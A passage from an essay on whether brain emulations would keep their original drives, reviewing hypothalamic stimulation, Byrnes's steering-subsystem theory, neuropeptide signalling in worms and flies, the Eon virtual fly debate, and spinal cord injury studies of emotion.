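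*Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus* (Parvizi, Veit and colleagues, 2022) describes a second patient, who had electrodes at 170 sites in the brain. When the team stimulated near a part of the hypothalamus that triggers attacks in animals, the patient reported profound shame, sadness and fear, but no anger. Stronger stimulation changed the effect, and the team also ran sham tests. Single pulses to the hypothalamus produced responses in the amygdala, the hippocampus and several areas of cortex, so the feelings may have depended on this wider network, not just the hypothalamus.

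A larger study suggests that such effects are not limited to one or two unusual brains. In *Mapping autonomic, mood and cognitive effects of hypothalamic region deep brain stimulation*, Neudorfer and colleagues looked back at 58 people with mild Alzheimer's disease who had received electrodes near the hypothalamus. They analysed 627 immediate responses, including changes in the body and in mood, and found that different kinds of response came from separate clusters of sites. Their maps of these sites separated the responses with an accuracy of between 0.67 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so location explained some effects much better than others.

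Brain stimulation can also produce positive feelings. Discover's *Brain Stimulation's Complex Emotional Effects* describes a woman with severe depression whose doctors tested ten electrodes in her brain over ten days. The feelings she reported varied with the site and settings, and included joy and relaxation.

An old objection holds that such reactions are not emotions at all. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of brain stimulation, recounts how Masserman stimulated the hypothalamus of cats. The cats showed signs of emotion, but these signs did not vary with the cats' surroundings and stopped as soon as the current did, and the cats often kept drinking milk or licking their fur throughout. Masserman concluded that the reactions meant little more than the twitch of a stimulated muscle.

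Masserman's objection may be right about his cats, but it does not fit the later cases well. Bejjani's patient explained her despair in words, and Krashes's mice searched the cage when there was no food and stopped when there was. A muscle twitch doesn't adjust to circumstances like this. Still, his doubts suggest that the builders of an emulation should check whether an artificial mood changes what the copy notices, remembers and chooses, and not only its facial expression.

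### A steering subsystem and a learning subsystem

Many of these experiments involve the hypothalamus or the upper brainstem, which are small parts of the human brain. The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a theory of why such regions matter so much to drives, which he developed partly with AI design in mind. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains it for general readers in the magazine Asterisk.

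Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. It produces little of use at birth, but over a lifetime it builds a model of the world and learns to plan. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits are largely specified by genes. It controls innate reflexes and sends the signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns to pursue. On this view, squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other mostly because their steering subsystems reward different things.

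This makes it hard to explain drives that depend on learned ideas. Marblestone would feel ashamed if he made a mistake in front of an important scientist, yet the genes can't include a circuit that detects important scientists. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains "Thought Assessors", each of which learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as crying or flinching, from activity in the cortex. Once an assessor has learned this, a thought alone can set off an innate reaction.

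If the theory is right, the woman's love for her children consists of innate circuits for attachment, learned knowledge of her two children, and learned connections between that knowledge and those circuits. A copy with her memories but without the innate circuits might recognise her children and know that she used to love them, but no longer care what happened to them.

Marblestone offers some evidence that brains can compute rewards as complicated as the theory requires. Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. Some of their dopamine neurons respond to whether a note has moved closer to the memorised version or further from it, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. The reward therefore depends on a memory and on the social situation, not just on pleasant things from outside. But Marblestone says the theory is "far from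 validated in its details", and it remains uncertain whether Thought Assessors exist or where they are.

#### Where brain cells are most varied

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) connects the theory to recent maps of cell types. Researchers made these maps by measuring which genes were active in millions of individual cells across the mouse brain, then grouping cells with similar gene activity. They found thousands of types of neuron. The greatest variety was in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, not in the cortex, where many scientists had expected it. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum have far more neurons but consist largely of the same types repeated many times.

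Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law. If a region has N neurons of K types, then roughly

K ∝ Nᵃ.

When the number of neurons doubles, the number of types less than doubles in learning regions (a < 1) and more than doubles in steering regions (a > 1). The proposed explanation is that a general-purpose learner can improve by adding copies of the same parts, whereas each innate drive or reflex needs its own parts.

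Chen and Macosko interpret the steering subsystem as a reward function specified by the genes. In machine learning, a reward function is the rule that scores what a program does. The chess program AlphaZero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and learned all its strategy from those scores. An animal's reward function needs many more entries, which in humans include pain, thirst, nausea, loneliness and embarrassment. They support this interpretation with rodent experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itch, nausea or a state like that of social isolation.

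The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing, so the paper isn't independent support for his view. The variety of cells in deep regions seems well established in mice, since several whole-brain atlases agree on it. The inference from that variety to a reward function is much less secure. One of Chen and Macosko's examples is swallowing, which requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. That could explain many specialised cells even if none of them makes an outcome worth seeking.

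#### Objections to a sharp division

Chen and Macosko accept that steering circuits change during life, for instance at puberty, with weight gain or after an animal wins fights. They compare this to updating the values in a program without rewriting its rules. *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat* gives an example in the hunger neurons, and reports that obesity also alters how well those neurons can drive eating. An emulation therefore couldn't combine a scanned cortex with a steering subsystem from a textbook human brain. Two people with the same cell types in the hypothalamus might still differ in how hungry they get.

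Steering circuits also influence the learning subsystem. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* links the hunger neurons to a lasting strengthening of synapses, the kind of change that usually underlies learning. This is compatible with Byrnes's theory, in which steering circuits train the rest of the brain, but it means that removing those circuits would also change what the learning subsystem later learned.

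A more serious objection is that stimulating the forebrain can also produce emotions and drives. According to *Differential Hemispheric Lateralization of Emotions and Related Display Behaviors*, the surgeon Wilder Penfield and his associates stimulated the temporal and frontal lobes of awake patients, who reported emotions, vivid memories and heightened drives that seemed entirely real. According to the same review, researchers had by then ruled out the hypothalamus and brainstem as the main source of emotional experience. In a study described in *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex*, fear made up 84.4% of the emotional responses to stimulation of the temporal lobe, mostly from the amygdala and hippocampus, both of which Byrnes places in the learning subsystem.

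His theory can accommodate this, because the amygdala might produce fear by activating circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, just as a frightening thought would. But in Parvizi's patient, signals also spread from the hypothalamus to the amygdala and cortex, so stimulating one region isn't enough to show which is essential. To find out, researchers would have to stimulate one region while blocking the other, and ask the patient what he or she felt.

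Other neuroscientists describe several layers instead of two subsystems. *Emotion*, a page from the online computational neuroscience resource CompCogNeuro, describes emotion as starting with brainstem and midbrain systems that sense the body. The amygdala connects these to sights and sounds, parts of the striatum and a region called the lateral habenula add further control, and the frontal cortex combines the result with the animal's goals. A modeller who accepted this account would be more reluctant to treat drives as a separate module.

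Mental illness also seems to involve both subsystems. Chen and Macosko note that genes associated with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are active mainly in neurons of the cortex and striatum, whereas the usual drugs for these conditions act on dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, which come from steering regions. A person's tendency to particular moods may therefore depend on both and on how they interact. For an emulation, the two-part division is probably most useful as a warning against copying only the cortex.

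### Why a copy needs both chemistry and wiring

Experiments on AgRP neurons show that a drive depends on both chemistry and wiring. Krashes and colleagues gave mice the same dose of the same drug in two versions of their experiment. The mice ate more when the drug's receptor excited their AgRP neurons and less when it quieted them. Littermates without the receptor had no surge in appetite. The drug's effect on hunger depended on which cells had a receptor for it, what the receptor did to those cells, and which other neurons they reached.

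The reverse experiment keeps the cells and removes a chemical. AgRP neurons go quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before its first bite, so something else has to keep the mouse hungry during the meal. In *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (2019), Yiming Chen, Essner and colleagues tested the three chemicals that these neurons release: agouti-related peptide, the inhibitory transmitter GABA, and neuropeptide Y (NPY). They blocked one of the three in each group of mice, stimulated the neurons with light for 15 minutes, then turned the light off and offered food.

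Mice without GABA or agouti-related peptide signalling ate as much as their normal littermates. In mice without NPY, the stimulation did not increase eating, even though their AgRP neurons had responded to the light. The researchers then left food in the cage and alternated two minutes of light with two minutes of darkness. Normal mice ate equally in both, but mice without NPY ate while the light was on and stopped within seconds when it went off. Using a virus to restore NPY in only the AgRP neurons made the mice behave normally, so its absence from other cells was not the cause.

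Mice without NPY still ate more when Chen and colleagues activated the neurons with a drug while food was present, and very strong light partly made up for the missing peptide. Earlier studies had found that mice born without NPY eat roughly normal amounts and have roughly normal weights, perhaps because other signals compensate. Chen's experiment therefore shows that NPY makes hunger outlast the firing that starts it, not that hunger requires NPY. Its groups were again small, mostly four to ten mice.

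Suppose human AgRP neurons work the same way, and someone built the woman's copy from her connectome and the firing of her neurons, with no variable for NPY. The copy might get hungry normally through the morning, then stop feeling hungry when she saw her lunch. The fault would be hard to find in the wiring map because every connection would be correct.

Adding a variable for NPY could fix this. In normal mice the hunger signal took about four minutes to build up and had a decay time of about 47 minutes, so the variable should rise when AgRP neurons fire and then slowly fall. But the modeller would also have to know which cells have NPY receptors and how strongly each responds, and the same for many other chemicals. Chen and Macosko report that the mouse atlases show dozens of neuropeptide signalling systems, many of which carry signals from steering cells to receptors across the brain.

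## Wiring and chemistry in small nervous systems and simulated flies

Researchers can compare wiring and chemistry more fully in small nervous systems than in the mouse hunger neurons, because they can identify every cell and, in a few species, trace nearly every connection. If wiring alone determined what an animal wants, a map of a worm's or fly's neurons should be enough to predict when it will feed, explore or rest.

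### One circuit, several rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It produces a pyloric rhythm, which repeats about once a second and moves food through a filter, and a slower gastric mill rhythm, which works a set of teeth inside the stomach. The pyloric rhythm continues after researchers remove the ganglion and the nerves that supply it from the animal, so they can record from known neurons in a dish while adding one chemical at a time.

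Eve Marder of Brandeis University has studied this circuit for about five decades. Her laboratory and others found that the same neurons, with the same connections, produce different rhythms under different neuromodulators. If an experimenter blocks the nerve that delivers modulators from elsewhere in the nervous system, the pyloric rhythm slows or stops. Dopamine, serotonin or the peptide proctolin can restart it, but each gives it a different speed and changes how long particular neurons fire. Some neurons can switch from one rhythm to the other. In 1990 Patsy Dickinson, Marder and a colleague reported that a single peptide fused two separate lobster circuits into one.

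Modulators do this by changing which ion channels open in a cell and how strongly its synapses act. A wiring map shows the connections a circuit could use, but chemistry helps determine which ones it uses at a given moment.

Marder's group also found that different circuits can produce the same rhythm. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified pyloric circuit with three model cells, varying the synapses' strength and the cells' electrical properties. About 2% of the versions produced a rhythm within the range found in real animals, and very different settings sometimes produced nearly identical rhythms. Later measurements in crabs showed that real neurons also vary. The number of open channels of a given type in the same neuron could differ two- to fourfold between animals.

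This partly helps emulation, because a copy might not need exactly the right value for every synapse and channel. But a model adjusted until it behaves normally may still have the wrong internal values, and the errors may appear only when conditions change. Marder's group warmed the ganglia of several crabs and found that their rhythms were similar at ordinary temperatures but broke down in different ways in extreme heat. Similarly, a copy of the woman tuned to behave normally after breakfast might still respond wrongly to a missed lunch.

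Grinding food is not the same as wanting it, so the crab experiments are only indirect evidence about drives. Experiments on worms come closer.

### Signals missing from the worm's wiring map

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons in its more common sex, the hermaphrodite. Researchers published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student at Harvard and MIT, points out that scientists still haven't managed to emulate the worm's brain activity. He concludes that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain.

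Modellers have to guess each synapse's strength and whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, so the failure may just come from wrong guesses. But direct measurements suggest that the map also leaves out a whole class of signals.

In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton University published a "signal propagation atlas" of the worm's head. They used light to activate individual neurons and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals spread differently from what models based on the wiring map predicted. Some responses disappeared in mutant worms that lacked the machinery cells use to release neuropeptides. In many of these cases no synapse connected the two neurons directly, but the first made a peptide for which the second had a receptor. Some of these responses began in less than a second, so peptides can do more than set a slow background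 state.

In the same year, Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez, William Schafer and colleagues drafted a map of the worm's possible peptide signals. For each pair of neurons, they checked whether one makes a peptide and the other makes a matching receptor. The resulting network is much denser than the synaptic one, and several of its most connected neurons had been little studied. The map doesn't show when a neuron releases its peptides or whether enough reaches the other cell to have an effect, and an emulation would need that information too.

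Chemical signals also affect how worms search for food. On a patch of bacteria, a worm alternates between roaming, when it moves quickly over a wide area, and dwelling, when it slows down and feeds in one place. Each state can last for minutes. In 2013 Steven Flavell, Cornelia Bargmann and colleagues reported that serotonin starts and prolongs dwelling, while a peptide called PDF does the same for roaming. Worms that couldn't make serotonin roamed for longer at a time, and worms without the PDF receptor dwelled for longer. The team could also prolong either state in normally developed worms by using light to act on the cells that respond to each chemical, which suggests that the mutants' behavior wasn't just a result of altered brain development.

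Hunger changes the worm's behaviour through serotonin as well. Well-fed worms slow down a little when they reach bacteria. Elizabeth Sawin, Rajesh Ranganathan and Robert Horvitz found in 2000 that worms that have gone half an hour without food slow down much more, and that this extra slowing requires serotonin. Half an hour of starvation probably changes few of the worm's connections, so a wiring map would look much the same whether the worm was full or hungry.

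### A fly brain with identical neurons

The fruit fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm's whole nervous system, but simulations based on its wiring have been more successful. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of about 127,400 neurons from a map of an adult female's brain. They treated every neuron as the same kind of "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. Input raises or lowers the unit's voltage, which leaks back towards its resting level, and the unit fires if the voltage reaches a threshold.

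Each neuron has a voltage v and an input g, which follow

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms,  dg/dt = −g / 5 ms.

When a neuron fires, the input g of each neuron it connects to changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

w = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 mV.

The sign is positive if the first neuron's predicted transmitter excites other cells and negative if it inhibits them. A neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. By these equations, a single pulse would have to arrive through about 160 synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire, so a neuron usually needs several pulses close together. Shiu and colleagues took the other constants from earlier work on flies, so 0.275 was the only number they could adjust. Nothing in the model changes with experience, and no neuron fires unless the experimenter stimulates some part of the brain.

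Because the model is this simple, running it takes little computing power. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, fitted it onto 12 chips designed to imitate spiking neurons, where it ran orders of magnitude faster than on conventional hardware. The differences between this model and a real fly are therefore not due to a lack of computing power.

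#### What the model predicted about feeding

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a jointed feeding tube. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run with the real wiring. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's particular wiring.

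They then compared the model with living flies. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger movement of the proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight of them can activate MN9. In a larger test, the team used light to activate 106 cell types in living flies, one at a time. The model had predicted that 11 would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 also did, contrary to the model's prediction.

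The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. Most cell types have no effect on the proboscis, so guessing "no" every time would have been right about 92 of them. The model's stronger result is that it identified 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect, with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% agreed with experiment, and the figure was 84% when this screen was excluded.

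The model also made some surprising predictions that were correct. Researchers had thought that the Ir94e taste neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, activating these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to override a strong sugar signal. Living flies behaved the same way. The model also predicted that the pathways for sugar and water share more than half their neurons. This led the team to silence the sugar-sensing neurons in flies, which made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis to plain water.

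This is good evidence that wiring contains much of the information about how a fly responds to a taste. But the experiments tested only the immediate response to sugar, and a fly's drive to eat also determines how strongly it responds to sugar after a meal or a day without food.

#### How hunger changes the same circuit

Two years earlier, much of the same team had studied hunger in this circuit in living flies. In *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2022) used light to activate each type of neuron in fed and food-deprived flies. Activating a neuron should have a bigger effect in hungry flies if hunger acts on that neuron or on something after it in the circuit, but the same effect in both groups if hunger acts only earlier.

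Hungry flies extended the proboscis more often than fed flies when researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons or either of two of the neuron types that receive signals from them, G2N-1 and Clavicle. Activating the motor neuron, MN9, worked equally well in both groups. Hunger therefore seems to amplify the signal near the start of the circuit, not at the motor neuron. Thirst can also alter the circuit. Clavicle responded only to sugar in hungry flies, but it responded to both sugar and water when the researchers made the flies' body fluid more concentrated, as it is in thirst.

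Dopamine probably accounts for part of the effect of hunger. Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues reported in 2012 that starvation increases dopamine signalling onto sugar-sensing neurons and makes those neurons more sensitive.

The 2024 model leaves all of this out. It has no variable for hunger, so stimulating its sugar neurons in the same way has the same effect, apart from random variation, however long the simulated fly has gone without food. A researcher could imitate hunger by making those neurons fire faster, but would then be deciding how hungry the fly was.

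The model also gets a type of neuron called Usnea wrong. In living flies, activating Usnea makes the fly extend its proboscis, and silencing it reduces the response to sugar, but neither happened in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, so they reduced the activity of a gene that cells need to process them. Doing this in Usnea alone had the same effect as silencing the neuron. They don't identify the peptide, but the result suggests that leaving out neuropeptides can cause errors even in a simple feeding response.

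Another mistake seems to have an electrical cause. In living flies, a neuron called Phantom triggers proboscis extension, perhaps by inhibiting a second neuron that normally holds the response back. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it does nothing. A wiring-based model's failure is therefore not always evidence of missing chemistry.

### Eon's fly in a virtual body

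Eon Systems connected this brain model to a virtual body in March 2026. According to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team combined it with a separate model of the fly's visual system and with NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and starts eating.

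The simulation alternates between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model calculates the response, and the software turns the activity of a few selected output neurons into simple commands, such as "walk forward", "turn" or "groom", for controllers in the body. The resulting movement changes what the fly senses next.

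Much of the skill is in the controllers, which engineers had already trained to imitate a walking fly, so the brain model doesn't coordinate the six legs. Eon Systems compares the output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals. The company also says it chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that the visual activity in the video is "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on behaviour.

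In the same account, the company says that internal state, plasticity (the ability of connections to change with experience), learning and hormonal changes are "largely missing". It acknowledges that hunger, satiety, arousal and mating change how a real fly responds to the same stimulus. Its virtual fly ate because its sensors touched simulated sugar, and the company doesn't report testing whether the fly would eat more after going without food.

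Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, made a much stronger claim in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, calling the simulated fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", though he acknowledged that it can't form long-term memories. The 91% matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 paper, which tested the brain model without a body. Most of those predictions concerned whether activating a type of neuron would lift the proboscis. Neither Andregg's post nor the company's technical account compares the embodied fly's behaviour with that of living flies.

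#### Would another brain have done as well?

Critics responded that the video couldn't show how much the brain model contributed. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a few rules, such as "if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward", would have produced a very similar video. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into leg movements, but Eon's fly had none of these neurons.

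Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington demonstrated this more directly by connecting a simulated worm nervous system to a virtual fly body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes. The team used deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to increase a score, to train another network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The combination learned to walk, so a virtual fly's ability to walk is not evidence that its brain model works like a real fly's brain.

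The Transmitter says that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, but the company describes controllers that learned by imitation and links it set by hand. Either way, the sphinx suggests a useful control, which is to connect a random or shuffled brain to the same body and see whether the behaviour survives. The 2024 paper included such a control for the brain model alone, and the real wiring clearly did better. Eon could have repeated it with the body attached. In March, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had released code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, so outsiders couldn't easily run the test.

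Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly". He prefers to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Commenters on the LessWrong essay debated whether better wiring would be enough. One argued that neurons become more interchangeable as brains get larger, so simplified neurons with the right connections might work well in a large one. Another replied that a tiny amount of LSD can greatly alter how a human brain works. Random errors might cancel out across billions of neurons, but a missing chemical signal would push many of them in the same direction. The first commenter answered that LSD affects even small groups of neurons in a dish, so modellers could detect and correct such an error before building a whole brain. This would work only for signals they knew to test.

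### Male and female wiring

The best evidence that wiring affects what flies want may come from comparing the sexes. Male flies court females and fight other males in ways that females do not. Berg, Beckett and colleagues mapped a male's brain and ventral nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (*Cell*, September 2026). Google's Januszewski and Jain, in *A connectomics milestone* (2026), call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

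The preprint of the paper, Berg, Beckett and colleagues' *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports a total of 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Checking the computer's tracing took an estimated 44 person-years. The team matched the male's cell types with those in earlier maps of female brains and found 7,205 types with the same form in both sexes. Another 114 differed in form, 262 existed only in the male, and 69 only in the female. The types that differed or existed in only one sex made up 4.8% of the male's central brain and 2.4% of the female's.

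Most of these differences are in higher brain centres. The sensory neurons and the neurons that control muscles are largely the same in both sexes. In several places, the wiring sends the same sensory information to different circuits in males and females, and these circuits drive opposing behaviours. This suggests a small part of the wiring can determine whether another fly's smell leads to courtship. A copy of a male fly that used a female's wiring would probably lack some male drives, however accurate its chemistry was.

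But the map doesn't show when a male will court. A group of male-specific neurons called P1 promotes both courtship song and aggression, although a fly can't do both at once. Experience also changes courtship. Berg and colleagues note that sex differences in behaviour probably depend on the physiology of cells inside and outside the nervous system as well as on wiring.

The public release of the map led to many online demonstrations in which virtual flies played video games, controlled a robot and traded cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) welcomes the public interest but insists that nobody has uploaded a fly. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said that the system was trained too heavily on one piece of music and made little use of what the fly saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program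 could then produce most of the behavior itself. Mineault thinks the new map could greatly improve simulations because it includes the nerve cord, but connecting sensation to movement through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

Mineault notes that a connectome leaves out the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of the cells. He also says that fly brains vary little between individuals and that their wiring largely determines their function, whereas learning shapes much of the function of a mammal's cortex. If so, wiring-based models may work less well for people than their success with flies suggests.

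### Testing a copy's changing drives

The people who build these models largely agree with their critics about what is missing. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, reported in 2025 that models still largely omit neuromodulation, which Sandberg and Bostrom had considered probably crucial. Researchers also have few ways to track neuromodulators across a whole brain, and most connectomes contain little molecular information. The team recommends recording activity, wiring and molecules in the same individual animals, using worms, fish larvae and flies, and then using the data to find out which details a faithful copy needs.

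A good test for drives would be whether a copy's behaviour changes with its internal state as the animal's does. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* similarly proposes checking whether a digital fly shows the same "state-dependent transitions" as a living one. Experiments on real flies suggest three changes to try.

| Change | What a real fly does | What seems to cause it |
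|---|---|---|
| Going without food | Extends its proboscis to sugar more readily | Stronger signals from sugar-sensing neurons and from two types of neuron that they connect to |
| Mating, in females | Rejects males and lays more eggs | A peptide in the male's semen, which acts on sensory neurons in the reproductive tract |
| Losing sleep | Sleeps longer afterwards | Partly a change in how easily certain sleep-promoting neurons fire |

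The last entry draws on work by Jeffrey Donlea, Gero Miesenböck and a colleague, who reported in 2014 that sleep loss makes these neurons more excitable.

A model based only on the 2024 equations would probably fail all three tests. Its voltages and inputs fade within tens of milliseconds unless neurons keep one another firing, whereas the effects of going without food or sleep must last for hours in a fly. The equations also don't represent a falling energy supply or a growing need for sleep.

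Eating more after deprivation is too easy a test by itself, because a programmer could add a counter that rises between meals and makes MN9 fire more, as in the earlier example of the game character. The 2022 experiments on hunger provide a stricter test. In a faithful copy, going without food should increase the effect of activating the sugar-sensing neurons, G2N-1 or Clavicle, but not the effect of activating MN9. A counter attached to MN9 would fail this test even if the copy ate the right amount.

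The builders should also publish their predictions before measuring living flies, and should not fit the model to the behaviour they plan to test. Otherwise, as with the simulated crab circuits, the model might match the animal under familiar conditions while working differently inside.

A copy that passed the hunger test but failed the mating test might still have an accurate brain model. The peptide that changes a female's behaviour after mating comes from the male and first acts in her reproductive tract. If the virtual body never sent that signal to the brain, even a perfect brain model would keep producing the behaviour of a virgin female.

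## What signals from the body contribute to wanting and feeling

In people, as in flies, some causes of wanting lie outside the brain. Nerves carry signals from the heart, gut and muscles, and the blood carries hormones from fat, the intestines and the sex glands. Neuroscientists call the brain's sensing of the body interoception. The philosophical argument for emulated drives requires a copy to receive the same signals as the original (premise 4), whereas Sandberg and Bostrom assume brain-centredness, which allows a fairly rough body model. Nobody can test on an emulated person how accurate the body model must be, but injuries, diseases and drugs have cut or changed particular signals in living people, who can describe what happened to their wants and feelings.

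### Emotion after spinal cord injury

In 1884 the psychologist William James proposed that an emotion is the perception of changes in the body. On his theory, someone who meets a bear is afraid because she feels herself tremble. The Danish physician Carl Lange published a similar theory a year later, with more emphasis on blood circulation. The physiologist Walter Cannon rejected what became known as the James-Lange theory. He pointed out that cats without a sympathetic nervous system, which makes the heart race and the hair stand on end, still behaved emotionally, and that patients with damaged spinal cords still reported emotions.

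If James was right, a copy with no signals from a body might recognise danger without being afraid of it, whereas Cannon's view implies that its fear would be much the same as before.

A spinal injury cuts the brain off from nerves that join the cord below the damage, so a neck injury removes far more bodily feeling than one near the base of the spine. Hohmann (1966), in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, used this difference to test the two views. Himself paraplegic, he was a psychologist at a veterans' hospital in California. He interviewed 25 men, five at each of five levels of injury, and asked them to compare their emotional experiences before and after the injury.

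| Feeling | Weaker | Unchanged | Stronger | Could not compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual excitement | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anger | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Fear | 18 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Grief | 5 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Sentimentality, such as tears at a film | 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 |

All five men with neck injuries felt less fear. One of them had dropped a lit cigarette in bed, out of reach, and was surprised at how calm he felt while he struggled to put it out. None of the five men with the lowest injuries felt less fear, and three felt more, mainly of falling. Another man with a neck injury still shouted and swore at injustice so that people wouldn't take advantage of him, but he felt much less anger than before and described it as "a mental kind of anger".

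The study has serious weaknesses. The men were comparing their current feelings with those from up to 17 years earlier, and they had aged in that time. There was no uninjured comparison group, and Hohmann expected to find decreases. Some of the same men had earlier told another interviewer that little had changed. They told Hohmann that they had not wanted to seem odd to an outsider, but that he was "one of us". They may have been more honest with him or more eager to agree with him.

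In *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991) tried to correct some of these faults in a study of 37 patients. Their interviewers had been taught both kinds of theory and told that they were equally valid. Patients recalled a frightening experience from before their injury and a comparable one from after it, then marked which statements applied to each. Some statements described the body, such as shaky hands, and others described thoughts and urges, such as a sense of having no control.

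Among the 23 patients who could recall two comparable frights, the average score for mental fear rose from 10.8 to 13.1, while the score for bodily fear stayed at 7.6. Mental anger also rose, from 14.8 to 16.7, but that increase could easily have been chance. The patients also rated how five emotions had changed in intensity, speed, duration and frequency. On 18 of the 20 scales, the average rating indicated more emotion after the injury. Among the 14 patients with neck injuries, the same was true on 16 scales.

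These patients were relying on memory too, and the study again had no uninjured group. A paralysed person may also have good reason to feel less in control, so a higher mental score needn't mean that the fear itself felt stronger. The average bodily score did not fall, so the patients as a group had not lost the sensations that matter to James's theory. Patients with injuries higher on the spinal cord did report fewer bodily sensations of fear, but Bermond and colleagues found no significant link between the level of injury and mental fear.

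Researchers still disagree about whether spinal cord injury weakens emotion. Pecchinenda, Gonzalez Pizzio and colleagues (2022), in *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution*, cite several studies in which emotion was weaker after injury, particularly when the injury was high in the cord. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested how the severity of an injury affects emotion through the body's automatic reactions. High injuries also make blood pressure unstable, which can slow thinking and disturb attention, so a weaker response to an emotional picture might have more than one cause.

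*Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury* (Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues, 2006) calls the evidence for an emotional deficit "equivocal". A later paper, *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016), reports that people with complete spinal cord injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty judging their own reactions to frightening and angry scenes.

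Based on these studies, fear is unlikely to disappear when most signals from the body are lost, but whether it feels weaker remains unclear. A copied person with a poor body model might therefore avoid danger much as before but lack the "hollow feeling" in the stomach that one of Hohmann's patients missed.

Even a complete break of the spinal cord in the neck leaves the brain with many signals from the body, however. Crawford and Frankel (1971), in *Abdominal ‘visceral’ sensation in human tetraplegia*, asked 66 patients with high injuries and 23 with lower ones about hunger, dread and nausea felt in the abdomen. The answers suggested that these sensations travel through the vagus nerve, which connects the internal organs to the brainstem without passing through the spinal cord. The patients also still had facial sensation and hormonal signals from the blood. A brain model with no body would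 lose far more than they did, so its builders can't assume that its emotions would survive equally well.

The face's contribution is less clear. A Gizmodo article on emulated bodies cites a 1988 experiment in which holding a pen between the teeth, which forces a kind of smile, made people happier. In 2016, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with almost 1,900 people and found practically no effect. Other ways of posing a smile may work slightly better, but the pen experiment is a poor reason to model every facial muscle.

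### Autonomic failure, sympathectomy and gut feelings

Spinal injuries interrupt signals both to and from the brain. Pure autonomic failure, a rare disease that begins in adulthood, mainly damages the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands. The brain can still sense the body, but a fright no longer makes the heart race or the palms sweat.

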